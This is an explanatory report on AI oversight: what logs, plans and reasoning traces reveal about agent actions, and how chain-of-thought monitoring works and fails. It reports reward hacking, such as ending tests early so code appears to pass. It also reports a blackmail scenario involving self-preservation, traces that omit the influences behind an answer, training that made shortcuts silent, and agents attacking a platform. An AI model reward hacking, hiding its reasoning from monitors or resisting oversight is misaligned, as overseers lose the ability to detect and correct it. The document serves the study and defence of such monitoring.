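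Finally, a mismatch in the log may come from software that changes the agent's call before the computer receives it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) looked for such changes in 47,828 shell commands from real coding sessions and other recorded runs. The command-line tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. The log therefore needs to record each call both as the model wrote it and as the computer received it.

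## What an overseer can infer from each kind of artifact

An accurate log shows an overseer (a person or another program) what an agent displayed and what it then did, but the overseer still has to work out what the displayed plan is evidence of. This depends largely on how the software connects the plan to the action, which the overseer can often learn from the agent's design before running any experiment.

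| Artifact | How it is tied to the action | What the overseer may conclude | What the overseer may not conclude | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree | A fixed rule picks the action from the visit counts | The visit counts determined the action | That the search changed the action, or that the positions in the tree could occur | Compare the action with the policy prior's first choice |
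| Selecting rollout | The planner carries out the action whose rollout scored best | A different set of scores would have produced a different action | That the prediction is accurate, or that a high score means success | Compare the rollout with what happened next |
| Conditioning rollout | The policy network receives the rollout as an input | The rollout could have influenced the action | That the agent carries out what the rollout shows | Swap in a rollout of a different action and keep the random noise the same |
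| Reasoning trace | The text is an input to the choice, alongside the original request | The text could have influenced the action | That the stated reasons are the real ones, or all of them | Choose again several times with no trace, and with a trace that argues for something else |
| Enforced plan | Ordinary code hands out or runs the steps in order | The plan determined which steps the code started, and when | That the agent did what each step describes | Compare the steps with the logged tool calls |
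| Unenforced plan | The plan is text in the executor's input | The agent proposed these steps | That it will take them, or that it took them because of the plan | Swap in a plan that differs in one step |
| Explanation written after the action | It can't affect that action | The agent gives this as its reason | That the reason is true | Change the factor it names and run the agent again |

Some rollouts, such as a video generated alongside Fast-WAM's movements, neither select the action nor feed into it. The overseer can treat these rollouts like explanations written after the action, even if they appear on the screen before it. They may still be good forecasts.

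### Two rows worked through

In the earlier position, the priors were 0.6 for move A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and the search visited the moves 19, 79 and 2 times. The program plays the most-visited move, so the visit counts determined the choice of B. The network alone would have played A, so the search also changed the move. An overseer can check this without extra computation if the program saved its priors.

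The overseer can't conclude that C was a bad move, because the search barely explored it. The tree also doesn't show why the network valued the positions below B as it did or, in MuZero's case, whether those positions are possible.

An overseer can infer much less from an unenforced plan. Suppose the log shows that the agent handling the lamp return looked up the order, checked the returns policy and issued the refund, as it had planned. To find out whether the plan caused the policy check, the overseer runs the task in a test copy of the system, 20 times with each of three inputs. The agent checks the policy in 19 runs with its own plan, in 19 with no plan, and in 18 with a plan that leaves the check out.

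The check therefore comes from habit. The agent handled the customer's refund properly, but an overseer who approves plans in advance has less control than they may think, because deleting a step from the plan hardly affects whether the agent takes it. If the counts had been 19, 4 and 1, the plan would have caused most of the checks, and editing it would have been an effective way to control the agent.

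### A stated bad intention and a clean trace

Overseers mostly read reasoning traces to look for signs of trouble. They have strong reason to investigate if they find a bad intention in a trace, but finding nothing wrong is usually weak reassurance.

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 run out of 100, and its trace states the intention in 60% of those runs. In harmless runs, 0.5% of traces contain a similar statement, perhaps because the agent considers a shortcut and rejects it. Bayes' rule then gives

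P(harm | stated) = (0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 55%

P(harm | not stated) = (0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 0.4%.

If a trace contains the statement, the probability that the run is harmful rises from 1% to 55%, so 45% of these alarms are false. Without the statement, the probability falls to 0.4%. If the agent does a thousand tasks a day, about four harmful runs a day will have traces that don't contain the statement.

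A model's statement can be useful evidence even if it had no effect on the action. In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied, sentences about self-preservation had almost no influence on what the model did, but they would have given any reader good reason to look closer.

A clean trace is weaker evidence because an agent may produce one for many reasons. It may have decided without needing text, or it may have left out something that influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested for such omissions with planted hints. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its trace acknowledged the hint only about one time in four.

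How reassuring a clean trace should be depends on how often harmful runs produce one:

odds of harm after a clean trace = odds before × P(clean | harm) / P(clean | no harm).

For some behaviours, a clean reasoning trace is considerable reassurance. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor another for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. In one case, the agent ended the tests early so that its code appeared to pass. Naru News reports that the monitor caught 60% of attempts at this trick from the actions alone and 95% when it also read the trace. If false alarms are rare, an all-clear from the monitor with access to the trace cuts the odds that the agent used this trick by a factor of about twenty, but there is no comparable figure for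 untested kinds of misbehaviour.

### Reasoning too hard to do without text

A clean trace is most reassuring when the agent could not have planned the harmful action without writing out its reasoning. The argument for this starts with the forward pass, the single run through a language model's layers that produces each token.

1. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many reasoning steps can follow one another within a single forward pass.
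2. Later passes can read the activations of earlier ones. But in a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, a result computed in the upper layers can get back to the lower layers only as a written token.
3. Reasoning with more consecutive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text.
4. If a harmful action needs reasoning that long, some of the reasoning will be in the text, where a monitor may be able to read it.

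This idea underlies *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. The paper describes monitoring as promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods. It also calls monitoring fragile and asks developers to consider how their training and design decisions will affect it. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added a second reason why monitoring works: models struggle to keep information out of their traces even when told to.

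METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends monitoring in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It examines whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and argues that safety analysis mostly doesn't need a trace that accurately represents every step. METR treats the trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning, and studies how the model uses it.

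METR repeated Anthropic's hint tests with modifications. According to PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, the models' traces were almost always faithful when using the hint required complex written reasoning. METR also built a detector that usually identified from a trace whether the model had used the hint, even when the trace was unfaithful. An overseer can therefore use a trace to infer what influenced a model's answer, even if the trace doesn't mention that influence.

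### Where the necessity argument falls short

Many harmful actions, such as deleting a file or sending someone a password, take one tool call and don't need long reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) addresses this in discussing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It concludes that developers must first test what dangerous things a model can do without a reasoning trace, and establish that it can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

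A model may also need a trace to complete a task, but not for the part of the task that concerns the overseer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that diagnoses patients. The model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory results into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass. The diagnosis depends on the text, but the text need not show how age affected it.

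They measured such omissions by adding a fact to the prompt. Let *p*₁ be how often the model gives the right diagnosis when the fact is present, and *p*₀ how often it does so when the fact is missing, with a trace in both cases. If the fact helps, the share of right answers that it influenced is at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

If the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, *R* is 20%. At least a fifth of the traces that lead to right answers should therefore mention the influence of sex. If only 2% do, the traces score 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1 out of 1.

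Bürger and colleagues counted a trace as necessary only if the model gave the right answer less than 1% of the time without one. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers that needed a trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. The model can't have been justifying answers it already had, because it could hardly ever reach them without writing a trace. But the method compares rates, so it can't identify which individual traces left something out.

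This is the strongest objection to the necessity argument, but it doesn't refute every version of that argument. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when the thing being monitored itself requires many forward passes in a row. They believe this was probably the case in an earlier study by Emmons and colleagues, in which monitoring worked almost perfectly.

An overseer should therefore ask how much reasoning the harmful part of a task would need. A scheme to sabotage a software project over several days would probably need a lot of reasoning about it, so a clean trace offers some reassurance. Rejecting a loan applicant because of their sex would need almost none, so a clean trace is very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

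Barez and colleagues object that a trace is not an explanation. An earlier version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. The objection applies less when an overseer uses a trace to raise an alarm, because one revealing sentence is enough. It applies more when the overseer wants to clear an agent of suspicion, because the trace would have to include everything important that influenced the action.

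### Measurements from 2026

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI researchers, measured how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its trace. Its score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72. One that raises an alarm every time scores zero, because it clears none of the good cases. Monitors that read traces did better than those that saw only actions, and longer traces were typically easier to monitor. The paper concludes that leading models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

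Other work measures whether the conditions for monitoring still hold. One such condition is low controllability, meaning that a model is poor at following instructions about what its trace should or shouldn't contain. Such a model will probably find it hard to keep a bad intention out of the text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that controllability was low across leading models. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually high controllability, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

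By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied controllability together with how much a model can do without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Models that predict text better before any further training can do more without a trace, as can models with certain changes in architecture. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without text.

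The decline is already visible in released models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that traces from GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those from its earlier models. OpenAI also said that Astra can do many more tasks without a trace. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, but still described the traces as legible and informative.

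Media reports attribute part of Astra's change to a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers more than once, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Such a design would weaken the first step of the necessity argument, because the model could do more consecutive steps of reasoning before writing anything.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist and an author of the 2025 position paper, gives three other causes in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool calls, many of which developers have to supervise in training. They are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without any written reasoning.

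Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for useful monitoring and propose a public indicator for each: the model must need its trace for complex reasoning, people must be able to read the trace, the trace must match the model's actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and monitoring the trace must add something beyond monitoring actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report some of these indicators, but none reports all five. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests, so nobody else can repeat the tests or compare one company's models with another's.

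According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice requires that the reports on monitorability requested in the position paper be filed with a regulator, the AI Office.

A monitor also helps only if someone runs it. Davies and Bearman describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running.

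### How training can break the link

Training can make traces look cleaner while the agent's behaviour gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

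Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, in a passage Cheng quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% fall was in how often the traces used hacking-related terms, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

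The traces became misleading during training. For a rough calculation, suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 at the start of training to 126 at the end. Silent hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned in the traces fell only from about 89 to 80. An overseer who counted hacking-related words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

The incident also shows that training can make a clean trace less reassuring even when it looks the same as before. If honest runs nearly always produce clean traces, a clean trace cut the odds of a hack by a factor of about nine (1 / 0.112) at the start of the run, but by less than three (1 / 0.364) at the end. An overseer couldn't detect this change from the traces alone, so after each round of training they have to re-measure how often the monitor misses known misbehaviour.

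OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by not supervising the model's reasoning during training. Pachocki explains that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad objective in its trace. OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly for the same reason, since a company that shows traces to customers will come under pressure to make them look good. But when traces are hidden, an outside overseer may not have the real trace to read.

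Training may also repair the link. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy one. They tested it on three models whose traces they had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. It isn't yet clear whether the method would work as well on a leading model whose traces had become less informative during ordinary training.

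### What to record for later tests

An investigator can run these checks after an incident only if the agent's operator kept the right records. Mahale's paper includes a specification of what an operator should store so that an investigator can return to one step of a run, change it and replay the rest. The main items are:

- The full prompt and output of every step, its position in the run, and the earlier step whose output it used. Without the original output, the investigator has nothing to compare a replacement with.
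- The sampling state, meaning the source of the random numbers behind each choice. The software should compute these numbers only from the run, the step and the number of the repetition, so that changing one step does not give every later step new random draws.
- What each tool returned, when it read any outside information, and what that information was. A customer's account may look different a week later.
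- The exact model version, together with the software and hardware that ran it.

Fixing the random seed isn't enough to reproduce a run. In one test that Mahale cites, researchers sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged because the server grouped requests differently as its load changed, which slightly altered the arithmetic. With software designed to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were the same.

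An investigator should first replay the run unchanged to see how much it varies. Any effect smaller than that variation could be noise from the server.

Some steps are dangerous to replay, so the operator should label each tool by whether it changes anything in the outside world and whether that change is reversible. The replay software must block a second payment, for example, and log that it did so, so that nobody mistakes the missing step for a result. The operator should also use a fixed rule for what counts as the outcome. If a language model judges the outcome, variation in its judgments will get mixed up with the effect of the change.

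Most of these records take little space, because they are short labels attached to data that the operator already has. Storing every prompt and tool result takes more space, and storing the model's full set of probabilities at each choice takes the most. Those probabilities make estimates more precise but are not essential. Computing random numbers in the right way adds no overhead if the developers build it in from the start, but they can't add it to a run that has already happened.

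According to Mahale, most existing logging tools let an investigator reconstruct the order of events but not replay them. The specification has not been tested on a live system, its cost estimates come from reasoning rather than measurement, and it covers only agents made of model calls and tools. The same principle suggests that a search program should save its priors along with its visit counts, and a robot's planner should save the rollouts it rejected as well as the one it chose.

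European law does not yet require records this detailed. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. The Act's logging duties for those systems start in December 2027, and for most of the systems the Act sets no minimum log content. Once the duties apply, companies will have to keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months. An investigator who starts work a year after a decision may therefore have full documentation of the agent's design but no record of what it did.
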